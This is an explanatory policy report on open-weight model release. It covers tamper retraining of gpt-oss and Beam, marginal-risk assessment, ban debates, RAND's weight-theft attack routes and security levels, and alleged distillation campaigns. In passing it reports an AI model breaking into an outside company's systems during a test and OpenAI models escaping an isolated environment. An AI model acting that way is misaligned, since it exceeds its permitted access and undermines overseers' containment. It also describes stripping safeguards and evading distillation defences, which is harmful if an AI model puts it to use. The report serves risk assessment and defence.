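Retraining considerably improved the model's performance in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On SecureBio's tests, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, but on most tests an existing open-weight model came close to the version OpenAI planned to release.

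In cybersecurity, retraining improved the model's results on professional-level hacking challenges by less than the margin of error, and it stayed below o3. On simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI published the original weights.

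OpenAI did not retrain the other open-weight models, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they already were. This would have made gpt-oss seem to add more risk than it did, which is safer than the opposite error. Using existing models as the standard is a more serious weakness. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could each add little risk but together reach a dangerous level. For example, if every developer may exceed the best open-weight model by 3 points, ten releases could raise the level by 30 points. They therefore recommended judging a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what is already available.

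Reflection AI relied mainly on marginal risk when it released Beam. It rated the model "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, meaning that Beam does not add materially to the threat from similar open-weight models. In outside tests commissioned by Reflection AI, Irregular found that Beam, as tested, did not materially change the cyber threat. But Reflection AI reported no tests of a copy retrained for harm. Such tests would be the best evidence of what a determined attacker could do with the model.

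Unlike OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, it included a small trial with people. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, half using Beam and half using Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6, but one Kimi K3 user's score of 56 accounts for most of the difference.

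Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial is too small to support this. Even if none of ten users succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 26%, by the calculation used for repeated model tests. The trial also had no comparison group working without AI, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It is better evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3, though the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

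### Whether filtering can work for cyber skills

All the filtering experiments described here removed biological or medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. It seems to work poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text. Hacking doesn't fit neatly into either category, because an attacker needs some specialised facts but also has to read code, notice mistakes and test ideas repeatedly, much as a programmer does when fixing a fault.

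The gpt-oss results suggest that general ability matters more than security knowledge. Most of the model's failures had little to do with security knowledge. It managed time badly, had trouble using its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Browsing the web provided useful information only 4% of the time. A developer that wants a good coding agent will try to fix these weaknesses, which will probably also make the agent a better hacker. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill.

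Reflection AI filtered material on cyberattacks out of Beam's training data, including collections of exploits, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods, but the model was clearly still capable of hacking. It solved 9 of 14 easy hacking challenges, about half of the 21 medium ones and the second-highest number of hard ones among the models compared. Overall, it did better than every other Western open-weight model in the test but worse than the leading Chinese ones. Without an unfiltered copy for comparison, nobody can tell how much the filtering reduced its skill.

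Information supplied in the prompt is also a bigger problem for filtering in cybersecurity. A biologist may need facts that are hard to find, but an attacker can usually give the model much of what it needs: the program's code, the published fix (as with Firefox) or the error message from the last attempt. Filtering might still make a model worse at tasks that depend on specialist knowledge, such as hiding malware from security software or attacking an unusual industrial controller. Rathi and Radford's success in separating medicine from biology is a reason to try, but a weaker reason to expect that a model could be excellent at repairing software flaws and poor at exploiting them.

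### What a developer could show today

For biology, a developer could now make a fairly strong case that a model is safe to publish. It could remove the dangerous material from the training data and measure the effect by comparing smaller models trained with and without it, since training a second full-size model would cost too much. It could then have an outside team with a large budget try to restore the knowledge, including by giving the model search tools and relevant papers in the prompt. A trial with far more than twenty people, some of them working without AI, would test whether the resulting model helps novices. The developer would also need to set an absolute limit on risk beforehand, so that it could not use someone else's earlier careless release to justify its own.

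For cybersecurity, a developer could run the same attacks but would have no comparable safeguard to test. It would have to argue either that the retrained model is too weak to cause serious harm or that attackers already have something as good. The first argument fails for a model that completes long cyberattacks by itself, and the second depends on what others have already released. Either argument must also leave a wide margin for later gains from better tools and larger token budgets.

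## The dispute over releasing model weights

If a developer publishes the weights of a model that is strong at hacking, attackers can remove any safeguards the developer can currently build into it. Whether the developer should publish anyway depends on how much attackers would gain from the weights, what other people would gain, and who has the right to decide.

### The case for publishing

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gave advocates of open weights a good example. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. They had to submit real attack commands and exploit code, and the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. With it, the company analysed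 a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company. A trusted-access account might have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its data to another firm.

Safety researchers need weights too. The tampering experiments, for example, involved retraining the models, which can't be done through a chat window. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection AI, which publishes open-weight models, complains that closed developers design their own tests, grade their own work and ask the public to trust the result. His criticism is a little less true now that outside evaluators work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, though they do so at the companies' invitation.

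Kostanyan also cites an estimate that three providers handle about 88% of American companies' use of language models through APIs. Open-weight models limit what those providers can charge. Mozilla reports that in September 2026 the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price. Small open models also reach people whom large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla mentions a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Neither use requires a model near the frontier, so a rule limited to the most dangerous models would not affect them.

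The US government provided the strongest political argument for releasing model weights when it restricted Fable 5 in June and customers around the world lost the model within hours. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that any business could download it regardless of borders, Lawfare reports. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. The US government cannot switch off a copy that runs on Rio's servers, and Alibaba cannot raise its price.

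### The case for limits

Releasing weights gives criminals the same independence, because the developer can't recall the model, monitor its use or keep its safeguards in place. In a November report, the chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives said that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). They also described attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, DeepSeek could not have noticed or stopped the attack. It is unclear how much the model contributed, because a skilled attacker might have managed with older tools.

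Biology may be worse, since defenders have no equivalent of a quick software update. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei worried that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. The evidence for this risk is weaker. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. This shows that the model did not refuse the request, but doesn't establish that its instructions would work.

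### Other ways to get the benefits

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, looked for ways to get the benefits of open release without releasing the weights, which cannot be undone. They did not object to publishing most models, but expected that some future ones would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They identified three aims of open release and proposed other ways to pursue each. To allow outside scrutiny, a developer could give vetted researchers deep access and pay people to find faults. To speed up useful research, it could put money and computing into projects with clear social benefits. To spread control, it could let the public take part in decisions about how it builds and governs its models.

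Developers have since made real progress on outside scrutiny, as METR's work inside Anthropic shows. The control that open weights give users is much harder to replace, because whoever grants access can withdraw it. A vetted researcher using Fable 5 in June would have lost access along with everyone else. People who want open weights mainly for safety research might accept Seger's substitutes, but those who want independence from American companies have little reason to.

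### Marginal risk and one worked threat

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that policy should rest on marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond what a criminal could already do with closed models, search engines and ordinary software. They proposed a six-step assessment of this risk and found that most earlier studies had skipped some of the steps. In their own analysis, the open models of the time added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, but considerably more in the production of fake intimate images.

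The table applies their steps to a newer threat: a criminal who uses GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into exploits.

| Step | Applied to GLM-5.3 and Firefox |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A criminal writes an exploit from a published fix and attacks users who don't have it yet |
| Existing risk | Skilled attackers already do this by hand, and some closed models can do it but often refuse |
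| Existing defences | Automatic updates, which reach users only after the fix is public |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Epoch AI's test, in which the model succeeded for about $1,000 per browser version |
| Ease of defending | Moderate for Firefox, which could shorten the delay, but poor for a hospital with old equipment |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | How many criminals lack the skill but have $1,000 and a reason to attack |

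Epoch AI's result shows what GLM-5.3 can do, but to measure what its release added, someone would have to give the same fixes to GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and people working without AI. The comparison should exclude closed models that criminals can't use, such as Claude Mythos Preview.

The framework is less helpful when models' abilities change quickly, because the baseline for comparison changes too. GLM-5.3 was much better at writing exploits than Kimi K3, so its release probably added substantial risk. If another developer released an equally capable model a month later, it would be just as dangerous but add almost no risk, and its developer could fairly say that attackers already had something as good.

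A release can be seen as making an ability available earlier. If a rival would have published an equal model two months later, the release gives attackers two extra months. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek could each make this argument about the other two, and each could be right. OpenAI's researchers warned about this ratchet when they tested gpt-oss.

A developer also has to decide once whether to release the weights, without knowing how much later tools will add to the danger. Kapoor and colleagues sensibly ask assessors to state their uncertainty, but their framework has no rule for what to do when the uncertainty is large. People will then delay or allow the release depending on whether they think developers should have to prove safety or governments should have to prove danger.

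### American policy in 2024 and 2025

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, took the second view in July 2024. President Biden had ordered a study of open weights the year before, and the agency received more than 300 public comments. It also reasoned in terms of marginal risk, and concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

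Monitoring makes sense if the government can respond faster than the danger grows. But a restriction imposed after a warning can cover only later models, because the model that prompted the warning is already on thousands of machines.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule on the weights of the most advanced closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that the department exempted published weights on the grounds that their economic and social benefits currently outweighed the risks. A company therefore needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for the whole world. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May. Its *AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, moved from tolerating open models to promoting them, partly because they could become global standards in business and research, but left the decision to publish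 with the developer.

### The 2026 debate over a ban

The launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July, a year later, tested this policy. Within days, officials were considering procurement restrictions, cybersecurity warnings and other ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. When Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, were "on the table". Z.ai was already on that list under its other name, Zhipu, but Hugging Face had still run GLM-5.2.

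On 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), asking policymakers to avoid broad or premature restrictions. More than 200 organisations and people signed within a week. OpenAI added its name after a few days, according to CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, but Anthropic did not sign. Many signatories had a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to whoever runs a model, so it benefits when more organisations run their own.

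Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one. He said a ban on use by American businesses would protect Anthropic's sales but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the letter that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but disputed its claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely and wanted tests to settle the question.

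The White House chose to exempt open models from testing rather than ban them. On 4 August officials told leading companies that its new voluntary review of advanced models would not cover open ones, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption also applies to Chinese models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026).

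MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the industry won more than it should have. He agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt open models from review. During a test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. That would exempt the model from the review even though Meta could no longer withdraw it, which is, if anything, a reason to test it more carefully.

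### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on whom the government wants to stop. Most American companies would obey, if only because their lawyers and insurers would insist. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that a ban would not stop attackers, because people around the world copy new weights within minutes and criminals abroad would download them.

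MacCarthy answers that attackers still need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and that both are subject to American law. He proposes banning only models that have failed a safety review, and compares the ban to laws against guns and child abuse images, which reduce supply without eliminating it. Khawam similarly thinks controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

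This is most convincing for the largest models, which most criminals would have to run on rented servers. But cloud companies would need a way to recognise renamed and retrained copies on the servers they rent out, and customers with confidential data would resist such inspection. Criminals will also have less need for rented servers as models small enough for a home computer improve. A ban might therefore delay a careful attacker by several months and deter many careless ones. That could help a lot against fraud and ordinary hacking, where the damage grows with the number of attackers. A ban offers much less protection against an engineered pandemic, which a single attacker could cause.

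MacCarthy concedes that servers outside American jurisdiction are the real problem and thinks the answer is cooperation with China. He would make access to the American market conditional on passing the same safety review, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part, but the August exemption removed that leverage.

### Beijing's position and the countries in between

Chinese developers have given practical reasons for releasing weights. Zixuan Li, director of product at Z.ai, said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" if people were to use the company's models, and also mentioned contributing to research. The words "right now" allow for a change of policy, and the House chairmen report that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

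The Chinese government supports sharing models openly, but within limits. President Xi Jinping praised open sharing at the World AI Conference in July but called for restrictions to keep the technology secure, according to Baker McKenzie's *Thought for the Week*. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a tiered system in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

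On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. It said they were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source releases. A spokesperson said that the revision "does not target any specific country" and that the great majority of AI technologies would remain freely exportable (China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026)). The draft would control the transfer of the technology but exempts foreign use through an API or a website, whereas Washington's June order stopped foreigners from using a hosted model.

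CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open weights, which would affect countries that hoped to build their own AI on them. Those countries would keep the models they already have, but they would have no guarantee of newer ones. Rio de Janeiro, for example, would keep its copy of Qwen even if Alibaba never published another model, but the copy would soon fall behind, and the city would have to find another supplier or train a model itself.

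Another article in Lawfare compares the situation with China's telecommunications projects abroad, where cheap equipment left buyers dependent on their suppliers for a long time. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. A downloaded model doesn't tie its user to one supplier as tightly, but the chips, software and technical help around it might.

### Safer American models and the House report

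The US government's remaining option is to compete with Chinese open models. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues for releasing weights on broader safety grounds. If the United States stopped releasing them, other countries would use Chinese models, whose safeguards Americans would have no part in designing. The United States has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, which it could use to develop better safeguards and share them. Hedlin also thinks that two countries with frontier open models would find it easier to agree on rules, because each would be giving up something similar. If China alone had such models,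 an American proposal would look like an attempt to cripple a competitor.

Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, with payment only on delivery. Agencies that benefit from running their own models would prefer American open ones. Closed developers could also sell others the right to train on their models' outputs.

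The payment scheme is attractive because the government could require a worst-case test, with the safeguards removed, before it paid. But an attacker will choose whichever model is most useful and least protected, so a safer American model helps only if the less safe alternatives are less useful or disappear. Good safeguards might spread to Chinese developers, as Hedlin hopes, but there are no lasting safeguards yet against the use of models for hacking.

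The House chairmen's report of 20 November is mostly about dependence on China. The chairmen investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese models for customer service, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen compare this with the spread of cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a list of the AI components in each product, systematic tests of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

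The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company can run a downloaded model on an isolated server without further contact with its maker, which is rarely practical for a telephone network. The chairmen have a stronger point about tracing. People can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products, so a customer may not know it is there. Ordinary tests may also miss unwanted behaviour that the developer trained into it. A list of components would help with tracing, whatever the model's nationality. The ban the chairmen recommend would reduce American dependence, but it would not have helped the South Korean banks.

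The chairmen also write that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite a Z.ai model that matched Mythos Preview at building exploits about five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. That lag is one month shorter than the one they say can no longer be assumed, and published estimates of the lag differ by much more than a month.

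### Disagreements about fact and about power

More evidence could settle some of this dispute. Researchers can measure how much GLM-5.3 adds to what criminals could already do and what it costs to remove its safeguards. They can also check whether hospitals patch their systems before attackers reach them, and investigators can find out whether the attacker in South Korea depended on the model. The open letter and Amodei disagree about whether wide access favours defenders, and it may well do so for browsers but not for viruses.

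Evidence can't settle who should control a technology that everyone may come to depend on. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes that an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open, but that open weights also let criminals avoid any gatekeeper. Two people could accept the same estimate of the danger and still disagree, because one is more afraid of an epidemic and the other of a few companies and governments deciding what everyone may ask an AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that when the effects of open models are uncertain, people tend to focus on the benefits or risks in whatever area they already care about most.

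The parties' interests make the two kinds of disagreement harder to separate. If regulators find open models dangerous, developers of closed models benefit and chip makers lose out. The House chairmen object to Chinese influence over American companies, while Rio de Janeiro has reason to object to American influence over Brazilian companies.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers release models in tiers, with more openness for models that have been shown to be safe. This would replace a single argument about openness with decisions about individual models, and many of those decisions would be easy. The hard decisions would still need someone with the authority to set the standard, and an American agency, a Chinese ministry and an industry body would probably set different standards.

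## Protecting weights and methods from theft and copying

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to protect them from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that weights are worth stealing because they combine the data, algorithms and computing used to train a model. For GPT-4, the computing reportedly cost $78 million. A competitor would need all of these to reproduce the weights, but a thief needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the network before training), which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1 million would buy at least 200 billion tokens of output.

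Someone who steals a model escapes the developer's safeguards, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. But a stolen model loses value as open-weight models catch up. If that takes four to seven months, as AISI estimated for hacking, a criminal gains a head start of about that length. A rival developer could gain more, because it could use the stolen model to help build its next model.

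### Attack routes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Many are ordinary computer crime, such as exploiting out-of-date software, tricking an employee out of a password or finding a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. An attacker might also bribe an engineer, place an agent among the job applicants or, in the extreme case, send soldiers to the data centre. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Some methods are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

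The experts helped RAND score how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. Eight routes were probably feasible only for the two most capable classes. RAND then defined five security levels (SL), each meant to stop one more class than the level below.

| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, or hackers who attack at random |
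| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Skilled individuals, or criminal groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Determined criminals and insiders | Well-known hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the same powers | The most capable agencies, with few limits on cost |

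At SL2, a company keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them and logs every sensitive use, but has little protection against its own staff. SL3 adds that protection by letting authorised employees reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and by requiring more than one person to approve sensitive access. An elite outside team also tries to break in. RAND offers these measures as benchmarks for companies to adapt, not as a standard that guarantees safety.

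Larger weights take longer to steal, which gives staff more time to notice. Copying a 2-terabyte model over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. If the company physically limited the connection to 10 megabits per second, it would take more than 18 days. RAND recommends work on such limits for the highest security levels, along with isolated networks and hardware that can run a model without exposing its weights. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and that developing the necessary measures might take about five years.

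Companies do not publicly state which security level they have reached, according to Thiergart's undated FAR.AI talk *Security*. Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If that is right, a disgruntled employee is a more immediate worry at some companies than a foreign military. OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on Astra in August 2026, but it used its own scale rather than the SL levels. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the top level into a standard that companies could adopt, while developers' security teams try to improve protection without slowing research.

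RAND's scores are probably too low for 2026 because they describe what attackers could do in 2024. Large-scale access to unknown software flaws was one of the routes that most divided the experts. Models such as Claude Mythos Preview can now find many of these flaws, so an attacker may need a much smaller team than before. RAND also focused mainly on human thieves, but an AI agent working inside a developer's network starts with some of an insider's access, and OpenAI's models have already broken out of one isolated environment. No developer has reported a model copying its own weights out, but the cuts to internet access that OpenAI made to contain its models would also make this kind of theft harder.

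### What distillation collects and transfers

One of RAND's 38 routes, distillation, needs no break-in. The copier sends a model thousands or millions of prompts through its public service, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the copier can also have the stronger model write tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, or grade the weaker model's attempts to supply the reward. Some copiers also ask for the reasoning behind an answer, because a model learns more from a worked solution than from a final result.

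The copier gets neither the weights nor an exact duplicate of the model, and still has to pre-train its own. If each exchange yields 2,000 tokens, the largest campaign Anthropic has described, with 13 million exchanges, would have produced 26 billion tokens. That is less than 5% of what O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used to train each of their small models in the filtering experiments. But it is a lot of post-training data, and it is cheap. Even at $125 per million tokens, the price Anthropic later set for Mythos Preview's output, it would cost about $3.3 million.

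A model's skills are harder to copy from its answers when its developer blocks the answers that would show them. The Decoder suggests this as a reason for Kimi K3's uneven results. The model did well on general benchmarks but scored far below the leading American models' average of 76% on ExploitBench. If its developer, Moonshot, trained it on Claude's public answers, they would have included plenty of ordinary programming but very few exploits, because Anthropic's classifiers block exploits.

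This is plausible, but a filter on exploits probably only delays the copier. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general gains in coding and reasoning, which a copier can still copy. Later open-weight models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, are already much better at hacking than Kimi K3 was.

Anthropic thinks copies are also unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, since the copier chooses which answers to train on and has little use for refusals. The copier could add its own refusals, like any other developer.

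### The campaigns alleged in 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and now said it had found "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences.

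Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, vision |
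| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of several tools together |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' prompts with other customers' requests. Accounts across all three campaigns averaged only about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might also reach. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

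Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its post describes this evidence but does not include the underlying records, so readers cannot check it themselves.

DeepSeek's researchers had responded to the earlier suspicions about R1 in 2025, during peer review at the journal *Nature*. They said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model would have absorbed AI-written text already on the web. But Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had made R1 through a distillation attack, and cited the company's paper on its use of external data. The two accounts differ on intent as much as on fact, because training on web pages that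 happen to contain ChatGPT's answers is very different from deliberately collecting those answers. In their reply about R1, the researchers also didn't address the 150,000 exchanges with Claude.

Fortune (2026) asked where the offence ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to false accounts, breach of its terms and a competitor's use of the results. A company that paid for the same answers under an agreement, as Hedlin has proposed for American open models, would be using the same technique.

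### Countermeasures

A developer can rarely recognise distillation from one prompt, because a request for careful data analysis looks innocent until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic therefore looks for repetitive traffic, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It exchanges technical clues with other developers and cloud companies, and has tightened checks on the student, research and start-up accounts that resellers most often exploited. RAND's SL3 includes a cap on the number of answers per set of credentials, but a reseller with 20,000 accounts can stay below almost any cap that a normal customer would tolerate.

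Anthropic is also working on ways to make answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. These aims conflict because a clear explanation of each step helps both a student and someone trying to copy the model. Hiding a model's full reasoning removes some of the most valuable training material, but it also gives outside researchers less evidence about why a model acted as it did.

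### How much copying explains Chinese progress

Anthropic argues that the rapid advances of the accused companies depend "in significant part" on skills taken from American models. It says observers who don't know this wrongly conclude that Chinese engineers have used innovation to get around American limits on chip exports. An article in Just Security similarly concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. According to ASIS International, US science adviser Kratsios has written that such copies can look comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

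Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) puts more weight on better algorithms, model design and cheaper inference. It accepts that the chip controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from building highly competitive models.

Anthropic's count of alleged exchanges doesn't measure how much any model improved, and it fits poorly with the idea that more copying produces a better model. MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges. Z.ai was not among the accused, yet its GLM-5.2 was the open-weight model that AISI found closest to the frontier in hacking in early July. Z.ai may have copied without being caught, and a small set of well-chosen answers may improve a model more than a large one.

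Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used the best outputs of Claude Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3, but the timing also limits how much those outputs could have contributed. Fable 5 was publicly available for about three days in June and then for two weeks before Kimi K3's launch on 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of post-training, especially if it worked as fast as MiniMax allegedly did, but it could hardly have built the whole model on them. Earlier Claude models are a more likely source of any large effect.

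A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the disputed answers and one without, but only the accused companies could run it on their own models. Both sides have an interest in the result. Anthropic sells the product it says others copied and supports the chip controls, while Chinese developers benefit from a reputation for ingenuity. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia GB300 chips, which, if true, would be a third explanation besides copying and skill.

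### Methods

A company could secure its weights perfectly and still lose the knowledge of how to make them. RAND chose to focus on weights partly because methods are much harder to guard. A model's architecture is little enough information for an engineer to memorize, and many researchers need to know it to do their jobs. At 10 megabits per second, stealing the weights would take 18 days, but a short technical document could be copied in a fraction of a second.

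Much of the knowledge of how to build these models leaves companies legally. Companies publish papers, and researchers take what they have learned to competitors. California, where several of the leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a rival. Trade-secret law forbids taking documents, but proving that someone used a remembered idea is difficult. Others can reach the same idea independently once they know that it works. Two graduate students were able to rebuild GPT-2 without its weights because OpenAI had described the method.

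Secrecy can still give a company a large advantage. If algorithms for language models improved 2.5-fold a year, as they did in image recognition, a rival cut off from two years of progress would need 6.25 times as much compute to match the company's results. That is an upper limit, since the rival would make some of the discoveries itself.

### Whether to withhold research

The argument for withholding is strongest for techniques that improve finished models. Davidson and colleagues found in their survey that many of these bring large gains at little cost. Publishing a better technique can immediately make every downloaded model more capable, including models tested before the technique existed. Nobody can recall a published paper or downloaded weights.

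But evaluators need the same techniques. If the best ways of drawing out a model's abilities stay inside a few companies, outside testers will use weaker ones and report that models are safer than they are. Publication also exposes mistakes. For example, other groups could find the weaknesses of the tamper-resistance method TAR because its inventors had published it. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the confidential research behind Mythos Preview in the same way.

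In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned against applying computer security's disclosure practices to AI without further thought. A researcher who finds a software flaw normally tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fix is ready. Disclosure often helps defenders because they can patch the flaw. There is no equivalent patch for a paper on a cheaper way to train models, and some of the harms it makes easier, such as mass manipulation, have no quick remedy.

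*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) presents an economic model of open-weight release, but the question in its title also applies to research papers. Secrecy may delay academic critics for longer than the rivals it is aimed at, because a rich competitor can often rediscover a method in months and may hire someone who knows it, while a university laboratory can do neither. Secrecy makes most sense for results that are dangerous, hard to rediscover and of little use for defence or evaluation. For other results, a developer could share details with vetted evaluators at once and publish them after a delay.

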